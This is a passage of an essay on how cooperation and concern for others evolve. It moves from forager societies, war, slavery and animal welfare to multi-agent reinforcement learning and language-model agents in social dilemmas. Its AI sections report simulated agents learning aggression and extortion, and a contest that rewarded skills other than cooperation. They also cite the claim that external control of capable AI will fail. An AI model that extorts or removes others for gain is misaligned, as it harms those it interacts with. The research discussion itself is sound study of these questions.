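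Richard Lee found examples of both mild and extreme measures during his fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter brought in a large animal, the others complained that it was skinny and hardly worth carrying. They told Lee they did this to stop successful young men from thinking of themselves as chiefs. Lee also recorded that when one man had killed several people, the community shot him with so many poisoned arrows that he looked like a porcupine. Weapons let weak people kill a strong one, especially in his sleep. In the earlier example of a shared resource, the stronger party left the weaker one alone only if she stood to lose enough by fighting, and against a coalition with arrows she could lose her life.

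Francesco Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, argues that ethnographic evidence does not support the idea that people outside the laboratory sustain cooperation through punishment that leaves the individual punisher worse off. This is a problem for generalising from the punishment experiments, but less of one for Boehm, because mockery carries little risk and a coalition that ambushes a bully divides the danger among its members.

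It is harder to show that our ancestors lived like this. Richerson and colleagues warn that the !Kung live on poor land and are probably unlike the average society of the last ice age, when many people hunted big game in richer places. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America, who could store salmon, had hereditary nobles and slaves. At Sunghir in Russia, people buried two children about 34,000 years ago with thousands of ivory beads, which suggests inherited rank, though not necessarily rulers. Among foragers who resist chiefs, equality often holds mainly among adult men. Even if coalitions of equals are an ancient human habit, they did not stop rulers with stored grain and paid soldiers from governing much of the world for thousands of years after farming spread.

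### Did executions tame the species?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham built on Boehm's account in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* summarises his hypothesis that men conspired to kill excessively domineering men, and that this selected against reactive (hot-tempered) aggression. On this hypothesis, our ancestors domesticated themselves, much as people later domesticated wolves.

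Even rare executions could have had this effect. If hot-tempered people leave 1% fewer descendants in each generation, and start out as common as everyone else, there will be about one of them for every 150 other people after 500 generations. That takes 12,500 years at 25 years a generation, a small part of our species' roughly 300,000-year history.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves. Wrangham and two colleagues estimated in 2006 that chimpanzees attack members of their own group hundreds of times as often as people in small-scale societies do, although the two kill at similar rates. Domesticated animals often have shorter faces than their wild relatives, and recent human skulls have shorter faces and smaller brow ridges than older ones. In 2019 Matteo Zanella and colleagues linked a gene that influences facial development to genetic changes found in modern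 humans but not in Neanderthals.

The comparison with domesticated animals relies heavily on a Siberian experiment in which researchers bred foxes only for tameness but also got floppy ears and patchy coats. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected them and some already had such coats. Human faces could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. And people might have become calmer because calm people found more partners, without anyone killing the aggressive ones. Archaeologists can't say how common executions were, because they leave too little trace.

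Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression from proactive aggression, which is planned and unemotional. An execution is proactive aggression, so the selection he describes did not remove people who were good at it. The men who could safely kill a tyrant could also kill a woman who broke a taboo or a youth who defied them. Removing bullies makes people easier to live with, but it selects for concern for others only if the surviving coalition prefers people who have that concern over people who just behave well.

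### Generosity and war

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model in 2007 in which generosity within groups evolves together with hostility between them. Each person in the model is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or parochial, meaning hostile to them. Altruists give something up to benefit their own group. Parochial people miss out on the gains that tolerant people get from dealing with other groups. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic will risk their lives in a war, so groups with many of them tend to win and settle the losers' land.

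Neither parochialism nor altruism does well without the other. A parochial egoist misses out on trade and never fights, and a tolerant altruist gives to others without helping to win a war. In the simulations, populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, parochial altruists were common and wars were frequent. In the other, most people were tolerant and selfish, and groups traded in peace. People in the peaceful state treated outsiders better, although they cared less about others in general.

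Bowles asked in 2009 whether real wars had been deadly enough to keep self-sacrifice from dying out. He collected figures from 15 archaeological studies and from anthropologists' accounts of eight forager societies. Both sets suggested that war caused about 14% of adult deaths on average, ranging from none to 46%. Without war, a habit of self-sacrifice that left people with 3% fewer surviving children would fall from 90% of a population to 10% in about 145 generations. Bowles calculated that war on the scale he estimated could offset losses of roughly this size.

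Critics disputed the estimate. Brian Ferguson argued that lists like this one favour famous massacre sites over the many cemeteries with no sign of violence. The Ache of Paraguay have the highest figure of the eight societies, but critics say the killers were armed settlers, not rival foragers. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reviewed 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies. One person acting alone committed over half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family feuds, accidents or executions. One society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, accounted for nearly half.

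Other finds support Bowles. At Nataruk in Kenya, archaeologists found at least 10 people who had died violently about 10,000 years ago, apparently foragers killed by another group. But in 2016 José María Gómez and colleagues estimated from the family tree of mammals that violence of any kind caused only about 2% of deaths when our species began. If the amount of sacrifice that war can cause to evolve is roughly proportional to the share of deaths from war, then lowering that share from 14% to 2% lowers the sacrifice from 3% of a person's children to about 0.4%. Genetic evolution could then explain only small sacrifices. Cultural evolution needs less war, because customs differ between groups more than genes do, and the people in a defeated group can survive but lose their customs.

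The model also doesn't show that generosity requires enemies. Shared infant care was correlated with helpfulness across primate species, and the Shoshone of the Great Basin kept peace among themselves over a very large region, which let families move to wherever there was food. But according to Richerson and colleagues, they too could assemble war parties of hundreds to fight the Blackfeet for bison country.

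### People who lack the usual concern

The same history produced people who care very little about others. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow feelings, manipulation and a lack of remorse. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled surveys of the general population and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy. The estimate fell to 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Rates among prisoners are many times higher.

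Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some of these people follow a strategy that succeeds only while it is rare. In an invented example, a lone exploiter does 5% better than everyone else because nobody is on guard. If his advantage falls by five percentage points for each 1% of the population that exploits others, exploiters settle at 1%. Small communities do take precautions. Jane Murphy reported in 1976 that Yupik people in Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, steals and takes advantage of women while the other men are hunting. When she asked what people used to do about such a man, one person told her that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking.

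Twin studies find that callous traits are substantially heritable, which Mealey's theory requires. But they would also be heritable if psychopathy were a disorder caused by many slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether exploiters left as many descendants as other people in the societies where we evolved, and nobody has good data on that. On either explanation, long interaction among near-equals made most people, but not all, care about others.

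### Conquest

The idea of a widening circle of concern is that people come to care about more distant others over time, from family to tribe, nation, humanity and animals. The philosopher Peter Singer defended it in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He credited much of the change to reasoning, because people who justify their conduct to others have to give reasons that don't simply favour themselves. How people treat outsiders is the natural test of the idea, because repayment and fear can't explain why people treat them well.

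The history of conquest is mostly discouraging. A norm can work very well among equals and still fail to protect them from a stronger group that doesn't share it, as happened to the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Their law against killing had largely kept the peace among them for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns. The Moriori met, decided to keep their law and offered to share the islands. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Of roughly 1,700 Moriori, about 100 were alive in the early 1860s, after years of killing, forced labour and disease.

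Some conquerors objected to what their own side was doing. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades pleading for the Indigenous people of Spanish America, and in 1542 he helped persuade the crown to forbid enslaving them and to phase out the grants that gave colonists Indigenous people's labour. Enforcement depended on people who profited from breaking the laws, and colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them. By then the crown had withdrawn the rule that would have ended the grants.

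### Slavery and its abolition

Slavery existed in most parts of the world for thousands of years, and few free people called for ending it altogether. European traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships crossing the Atlantic. Most of the countries involved then abolished slavery within about a century.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when its Caribbean colonies stopped being worth much. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still growing and profitable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If he is right, Britain acted against its economic interest. By one estimate from the time, some 300,000 people had already given up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s, and they could expect nothing from the slaves in return. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape calculated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of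 its national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort. British abolition is probably the best historical evidence that concern for powerless strangers can change what a great power does.

But even this case is mixed. Kaufmann and Pape think many campaigners wanted above all to cleanse their own country of sin, and that they succeeded partly because they held the balance of power between rival parties. When Parliament freed the slaves in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the slaves nothing. The slaves also had some power. Those in Haiti had won their freedom by war, and a revolt of tens of thousands in Jamaica in 1831 persuaded many in Britain that slavery would become too dangerous to maintain. In the United States, where slaveholders had far more power in government than in Britain, slavery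 ended only after a civil war that killed at least 600,000 people.

### Farm animals

How people treat animals is a clearer test of their concern for those who can't reciprocate than how they treated slaves. Slaves could revolt, escape and publish accounts of their lives, and their descendants could vote, but animals can do none of these things. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds. The number slaughtered has risen several-fold since the 1960s, while many countries have extended legal rights to more people.

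The law tends to protect animals most when people give up least by protecting them. In most American states, cruelty laws that cover dogs exempt customary farming practices, so a farmer may do things to a pig that would be a crime if done to a pet. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs or less able to suffer, but people want to eat them. The federal law on humane slaughter also excludes poultry, which make up more than 95% of the land animals Americans kill for food.

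Farm animals do have some legal protection, though, which power and interest alone can't explain. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012. In 2008, about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on cages too small for a hen to spread her wings. Cage-free eggs were still a small part of the market then, so many of those voters must have been buying eggs from caged hens. They would accept a higher price if everyone had to pay it, but would not choose to pay it alone.

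## Simulated agents that learn or evolve from scratch

The Californians who voted against cages had inherited feelings that evolved over millions of years and had grown up among people who taught them what to care about. Simulations can leave out both influences. Researchers put programs that know nothing about human behaviour into a social dilemma, let them learn or evolve, and see whether they come to cooperate.

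Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning. An agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually does more of whatever has led to high rewards. It ends up with a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation it observes. When several agents learn in the same world, each one's rewards depend on the others' behavior, which keeps changing because they are learning too. "Independent" learners treat the others as part of the environment.

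The programmer chooses the reward. An agent rewarded only for the apples it collects is selfish by design, and if it is also rewarded for apples that other agents collect, the programmer has built in concern for those agents. (Strictly, the reward only trains the agent, which may end up wanting something else or nothing at all.) So an experiment can show that interaction produces a cooperative motive only if the reward didn't already include concern for others.

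### What selfish learners do

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out what independent learners do in dilemmas such as whether to give up 1 point so that another player gains 3. If two selfish learners play single rounds and remember nothing about earlier ones, the only stable pair of policies is for neither player to give. A pair is stable if each policy is the best reply to the other.

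Selfish learners also do badly in more realistic worlds. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied groups of five agents in two simple video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. Selfish learners failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game.

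In the five-agent version of a third game, Escape Room, three agents must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave through a door and get 10 each. The group could earn 17 points in total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that selfish learners never learned to pull the lever, because pulling it only benefits other agents.

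Selfish learners occasionally seem to cooperate in single rounds, but Geng and colleagues show that this can be a mistake in learning. Two identical learners that rarely try anything new tend to switch between giving and keeping at the same time. Each therefore mostly tries keeping when the other is keeping too, and underestimates how much it would gain by keeping while the other gives. With the gift above, this can happen if they act at random less than about 42% of the time and start with high enough expectations. If they act at random more often, the cooperation disappears.

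Learners can also become aggressive without any reward for aggression. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time.

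As an illustration, suppose a patch yields one apple per step and two agents share the apples equally. An agent that spends five steps aiming gives up 2.5 apples, but gains 12.5 by removing its rival for 25 steps. If there are more apples than either agent can pick, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. In the experiment, the agents also left each other alone when apples were very plentiful.

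### When patience helps

The main thing that can make selfish learners cooperate is a future they care about. Let $\delta$ again be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. Geng and colleagues let two learners play the gift game repeatedly and remember the previous round. One stable policy was win-stay lose-shift. Under it, a player who keeps her point once gets 3 and then 0 before giving resumes. If she gives in both rounds she gets 2 and 2, which is better when

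$$2+2\delta>3,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta>\tfrac12.$$

Tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome of learning, because a learner whose partner plays it does best with a different strategy. A patient learner does best to give every time, even after the partner has failed to give, because that restores cooperation, while an impatient learner does best never to give.

Reputation can sustain cooperation between agents with no shared past. Suppose strangers see each other's record with probability $q$ and refuse to give to anyone with a bad one. Giving is then stable if $\delta q$ is above 1/3, so at $\delta=0.9$ they must see the record more than about 37% of the time. Two patient learners may also give unconditionally if any failure to give damages the environment and makes the next gift worth less. This is harder in larger groups, because each member has less influence on the outcome. In one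 of the simulated games, the group received 2.8 times what a member contributed in good conditions and 1.2 times in bad ones. Geng and colleagues' formula implies that very patient learners can sustain cooperation in this game in groups of up to four.

These conditions determine whether cooperation lasts once agents have learned it. Mutual defection is often stable too, and the simulated agents started from it. They escaped partly by luck, because each update used a small sample of rounds, and an unrepresentative sample could push them towards cooperation. The simulations also made cooperation attractive, since each gift gave the recipient five times what the giver lost and $\delta$ was 0.999.

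Leibo and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of patience in Gathering, where agents that gave more weight to the future were *more* aggressive. The two results are compatible because the games differ in what happens after a defection. In the gift game, an agent that takes advantage of its partner gains points now but faces retaliation later. In Gathering, an agent spends time aiming now and collects apples later, while its rival is gone and can't respond. This is a milder version of the situation in the earlier calculation about seizing a shared resource, where patience also made attack more attractive. Patience favours cooperation between parties who will still be able to punish each other, but may favour aggression when one can remove the other.

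### Whether larger networks cooperate more

If social life rewards intelligence and intelligence brings cooperation, agents with larger neural networks should cooperate more. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether social life rewards intelligence by evolving populations of 50 small neural networks. Each network played every other in its population in a repeated game, using both players' latest scores to decide whether to cooperate. Mutations could add or remove neurons. A network's chance of reproducing depended on its average score minus a penalty for each neuron, so neurons spread only if they raised its score enough to offset the penalty.

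Over 50,000 generations, the networks evolved many familiar strategies, including versions of tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Extra neurons helped most when cooperation was rising from a low level. If everyone always defects, a network needs no neurons to do the same. Once some players cooperate, a network benefits from telling them apart from defectors, and then from outwitting players who are trying to do that. Some networks evolved to cooperate at first and defect later.

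The results gave less support to the second half of the idea. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average, although they reached higher peaks of cooperation. In a milder game, where cooperating is the better choice if the other player won't, larger networks made almost no difference to average cooperation. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles, as in the simulations described earlier, because once defectors were rare, simple cooperators with fewer neurons did just as well as clever ones.

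This result supports the social explanation of intelligence better than most comparisons of primate brains do, because in the model social interaction causes intelligence to evolve. It doesn't support the idea that intelligence that evolves socially comes with goodwill. The experiment also can't show whether the networks have motives or only follow rules, because each network maps the last scores directly to the next move.

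Leibo and colleagues varied network size too, in learners that did not evolve. In Gathering, larger networks made agents more aggressive. In Wolfpack, a game where two wolves hunt the same prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it, larger networks made agents hunt together more often. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the larger networks got better at whichever behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

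If that explanation is right, greater ability should increase cooperation where cooperating takes more skill than exploiting others, and reduce it where exploiting takes more skill. The findings therefore give little support to predictions that intelligence by itself will make advanced AI either kinder or more ruthless. The networks were tiny, though, with two layers of 32 units in the standard version, and they did not reason about each other's plans.

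Whether cooperation evolves also depends on factors other than intelligence and payoffs. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that a population could settle on either cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much players remembered. All three affect how well a player can predict an opponent's moves.

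Selection can also produce cooperation limited to one's own kind. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and evolved some new ones. Some of the evolved strategies developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which copies recognise each other, although nobody had programmed them to distinguish insiders from outsiders. For example, a strategy might cooperate, defect and cooperate again, and from then on cooperate only with partners that opened the same way. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes.

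### Concern that the programmer puts in

Because selfish learners fail so often, many researchers change the reward. Hughes and colleagues applied Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike having less or more than others, to groups of agents. Agents seldom eat apples at the same moment, so each compared its running total of rewards with the others' totals, and older rewards gradually counted for less. In the version that worked best, an agent lost 5 points for being one point below everybody else and 0.05 points for being one point above.

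Dislike of being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues liken to guilt, worked best in Cleanup. It led agents that ate while others cleaned to do more cleaning, but it worked only when enough agents had it. Dislike of being behind, which they liken to envy, worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent out of five was enough to improve the result. Agents in these games can fine each other with a beam, and the envious agent fined those that took too much.

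Both feelings help agents learn to avoid delayed harm. The harm from stripping a patch of apples appears long after the act, so a learner struggles to connect the two, but inequality appears at once and works as an early warning. This fits Millidge's view that values are shortcuts for agents that can't work everything out. It also suggests that a learner with better foresight would benefit less from these feelings.

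Envy can also do a lot of damage. Mohamed and colleagues tested the same kind of agent in a similar harvesting game with seven players, where a hit took 50 points from the victim and 1 from the attacker. Agents that could see one another's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and the group finished with an average of about −1,900 points. Like the punishment experiments in Muscat and Athens, this result shows that the power to punish doesn't by itself produce cooperation.

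Direct concern for the other's reward might be safer than envy. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper that went online in July 2026, combined such concern with a preference for equal outcomes. With two agents, the utility function is

$$u=\left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

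where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rewards that each can expect, $\alpha$ measures selfishness, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger preference for equality. In Cleanup they used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$. If each agent gets 10 apples, the result is worth 10 to either of them. If one gets all 20, it is worth only 0.05 to the one who has them and 3.4 to the one who has none.

They ran Cleanup ten times with each kind of agent, in a difficult version where half of all attempts to clean failed:

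| What each agent's reward depended on | Both cleaned | One cleaned | Neither cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own apples | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The average of both agents' apples | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Its own apples, with a dislike of inequality | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Concern for the other plus a preference for equality | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The combined preference also produced the most apples, about 2.6 times as many as selfishness. The second row shows that results can be a poor measure of kindness. Both agents in that row aimed only at the common good, yet they settled into an arrangement where one did all the cleaning. The arrangement was unequal and, here, also inefficient, though such an arrangement isn't necessarily unkind.

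In all these experiments the agents could see each other's rewards, but people have no such direct access to each other's pleasure or pain. Mohamed and colleagues removed this access in a paper of October 2026. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then used that prediction to estimate the others' rewards from what it could observe of them, much as people imagine themselves in somebody else's place. The programmers still built in the agents' concern for others.

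This was enough for cooperation in all three games. In Escape Room, agents that had enjoyed leaving through the door recognised its value to others, and some versions reached the full 17 points, but the same agents pulled the lever every time. In Cleanup, the agents in the most productive group had access to each other's true rewards and simply valued each other's gains. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. Agents that estimated each other's rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the work and the apples almost equally.

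An agent that judges others by its own experience can only judge them accurately if they are like itself. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild difference by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, and the agents still cooperated. But they acknowledge that the method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different kinds of events. An agent that has only valued apples has no reason to guess that another creature suffers from cold. Even a well-meaning agent could neglect those unlike itself because it misunderstands what is good for them.

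### Concern that evolves

In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closer to evolving a motive. They gave each agent in Cleanup and Harvest a small additional network that turned all the players' recent rewards into an internal reward for that agent. Each agent learned its behaviour within its lifetime, guided partly by this internal reward, while the reward network evolved over generations. The design made it possible for agents to care about other players' rewards, but the researchers didn't decide in advance whether or how they would.

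Whether useful reward networks evolved depended on how selection worked. Agents cooperated little when they met at random and passed on their own reward networks according to their individual success. Cooperation improved when cooperative agents mostly played with one another, and also when all the members of a group shared one reward network, which spread according to the group's total earnings. These results agree well with the models of evolved preferences, in which assortment lets a motive spread even if nobody else can see it.

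The internal reward that evolved in Wang's experiment was a motive in the sense those models use, because it responded to how others were doing and shaped what the agent learned to do. But the researchers had to build in assortment or competition between groups to get it, because repeated encounters with other agents were not enough.

In 2020, Bowen Baker of OpenAI trained agents in games where he randomly changed, from one game to the next, how much each agent shared in the others' rewards. He gave the agents only uncertain information about who shared with whom, so they often had to infer from the others' behaviour who was on their side. The agents learned to return favours, to take account of how others had treated third parties, and to form teams. They did so even in social dilemmas where each was rewarded only for its own success.

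Baker's agents seem to have learned a policy that works well when allegiances are unclear. Even a selfish agent has reason to help someone who may be on its side and to stop if they don't respond. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how reciprocity can arise than of whether the agents cared about anyone. Concern for others was part of their training, but the reciprocal behaviour could have remained useful without it.

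### Training against varied partners

In February 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues at Google reported that selfish agents could learn to cooperate without any social rewards. The agents were sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything so far, as language models do, but they had no human text to learn from. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixture of other learning agents and simple fixed strategies, so they had to work out during each game what kind of partner they had and adjust to it.

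This ability made them vulnerable to the extortion that Press and Dyson described. Agents learned to extort each other, and when both did so, they moved towards mutual cooperation. Agents that trained only against one another, and not also against fixed strategies, ended up defecting.

The method is promising because it needs few special assumptions and resembles the way developers already train large models. But each agent cooperated because its partner could make defection unprofitable, which is not a reassuring motive. An agent trained the same way with someone who adapts to its behaviour but can't push back would have learned to extort them.

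Tests with unfamiliar partners can also reward the wrong abilities. In Melting Pot, a collection of social games from DeepMind, researchers train agents in one group and then place them among strangers. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on it, and the organisers tested their agents in 51 new situations. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later examined what the scores had measured by estimating how well each entry coped with seven social demands, such as returning favours, forgiving and following conventions, and how well it did in situations without any of them.

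The model multiplies an entry's chances of success on each of the seven social demands. Suppose the chance is 0.95 for any demand that is absent. In a situation with no social demands, the entry's expected score is $0.95^7$, or about 0.70. If it returns favours only half the time, its expected score in a situation that requires only this falls to $0.5\times0.95^6$, or about 0.37. By comparing many situations, the model can separate general competence from particular social abilities.

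The highest-scoring entries stood out mainly in situations without social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at returning favours and following conventions. The winner used rules its makers wrote by hand for particular games. The profiles are rough, because several demands appeared in only a few situations and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. But they show that even a contest designed to find cooperative agents can select for something else. A developer who keeps whichever system scores best on a test of kindness could likewise select for something other than kindness.

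### Softmax

One company, Softmax, has made this kind of training its whole approach to safety. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, founded it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear argues that controlling a very capable AI from outside will eventually fail, and that it would be wrong if the AI were a being with interests of its own. He wants AI systems to care about the people and other agents around them. Softmax calls this goal "organic alignment" and compares it to the way cells come to act as parts of one body.

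Shear proposes to train agents in simulations of a huge range of social situations, including competition, teamwork and switching sides. This is somewhat like how language models learn from a huge range of text. He expects the agents to learn to understand other minds and to see themselves as members of larger groups. Softmax has released code for game worlds in which agents have to work together, so other researchers can try parts of this approach.

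Other groups' published results support some of the plan. Baker's agents and the sequence models both learned to cooperate because their training included varied relationships or partners, which is close to what Shear has in mind. But Softmax most needs to show that cooperating leads to caring, and essays and training code can't show that. A more direct test would be to train agents together for a long time and then introduce someone they can harm but who can't help or harm them. If the agents gave up reward to spare that person without having been trained to, Shear would have real evidence that cooperating can lead to caring.

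The comparison with cells raises another difficulty, because shared genes and policing keep a body's cells working together without any of them caring about the others. Wang's shared reward networks work similarly, since a network spread only if the whole group did well. To extend this arrangement to people, designers would have to make an AI system's success depend on how well people do, including people who have no say in its training.

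## Language model agents in games and in deployment

Language models learn from human culture before they ever face a social dilemma. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including moral philosophy, children's stories and accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. Its developer then trains it to be helpful and to avoid harm. So if two such models cooperate, the cause may be this training rather than their interactions with each other.

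Experiments with language models can show whether the cooperation that agents start with lasts once they compete and the losers are removed. If the agents were already cooperative, their cooperation during the experiment isn't evidence that competition produces it. These experiments are less useful for finding out what goals a model has of its own, because experimenters often assign it goals in the prompt, the written instructions it receives at the start.

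### Advice passed down the generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. The agents take turns giving for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so a donor can gain from giving only through reputation. Before deciding, a donor sees what the recipient last gave, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

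If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the group's wealth grows by half in the first round and doubles in each of the other 11, so the agents finish with an average of 30,720 units. After the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. The experiment runs for ten generations in all.

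The three models gave very different results over five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average over the generations, while GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer in every run. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, the agents grew richer for a while and then their wealth crashed. In the strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print as typical, the opening donation rose from 40% of an agent's units in the first generation to 62% in the tenth for Claude, and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

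Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. Average donations in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54% in those three runs, and 44 and 47% in the other two. Cooperation may grow only if initial donations are above a threshold near 50%, but five runs are too few to establish this.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest three reasons for Claude's success. Its agents gave more at the start, they may have been better at withholding gifts from free-riders, and new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, whereas new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The third reason could raise donations even without selection for generosity. If survivors were no more generous than the agents they outlasted, but new agents always gave 4 percentage points more than the survivors, the average donation would rise by 2 points a generation, since new agents make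 up half of each generation. By the tenth generation, it would have risen by 18 points. Selection did seem to play some part, since it favoured more generous agents in six generations of the most successful Claude run, compared with two in the GPT-4o run.

In another version, donors could pay to take away twice as many units from the recipient as they spent. Having this option helped the Claude agents somewhat, though they rarely used it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. As with the students in Boston and Athens, outcomes under the same rules depended on the players' existing dispositions.

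The prompt told every agent to finish with as many units as possible, so even the generous agents had a selfish reason to give.

### Strategies that compete

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar published a comparison of four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It repeats the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), in which a model writes a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves one at a time. This lets the model plan at a higher level, and people can read the strategy before anyone uses it.

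Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into code. It did this under three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, one disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Zúñiga Bolívar then used the scores to simulate selection among 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. High scorers were more likely to spread, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. Each condition was run 500 times. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the agents, which is 33% if it starts with four and 67% if it starts with eight. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, from the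 lowest result among the three prompts to the highest. "With errors" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |

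The first of Zúñiga Bolívar's four hypotheses was that newer models would keep the cooperative leaning that the 2025 study found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With equal starting numbers and no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two. Without errors, aggressive strategies never did better than their starting share, even when they began as the majority. Errors, which are also a problem for tit-for-tat, improved the aggressive strategies' results in every combination. When there were errors and aggressive strategies began as the majority, they beat their starting share in three combinations (the paper's text gives two, but its table shows three).

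The evidence was mixed for the second hypothesis, that better reasoning would produce better aggressive strategies. The third, that different companies' models would differ, held up, although two Google models also differed a good deal from each other. The fourth was that newer models would cope better with errors. Errors lowered the cooperative attitude's share of wins by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study, but the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

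With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's winning "cooperative" strategies cooperated with each other in practically every round, but with aggressive strategies in fewer than 3% of rounds. They therefore earned 3 points a round against each other, while an aggressive strategy earned about 1.1 against them. This repeats Axelrod's result, which was presumably in the models' training data. The prompt also assigned the attitudes, so the experiment shows which attitude wins when a model writes the strategies for both sides, but not which attitude the model would have produced without that instruction.

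Rewriting raised the average score of Claude's aggressive strategies from 61% to 91% of the cooperative strategies' score. When the aggressive strategies began as the majority, they took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%. Zúñiga Bolívar reads this as a warning that asking a model to improve its strategy can make aggression more successful, but the rewritten strategies had become more successful largely by cooperating. They earned 2.4 points a round from one another, where mutual defection would have given them 1. The gap in cooperation between the aggressive and cooperative strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16, so it would be hard to tell from the moves alone which strategies came from the aggressive prompt.

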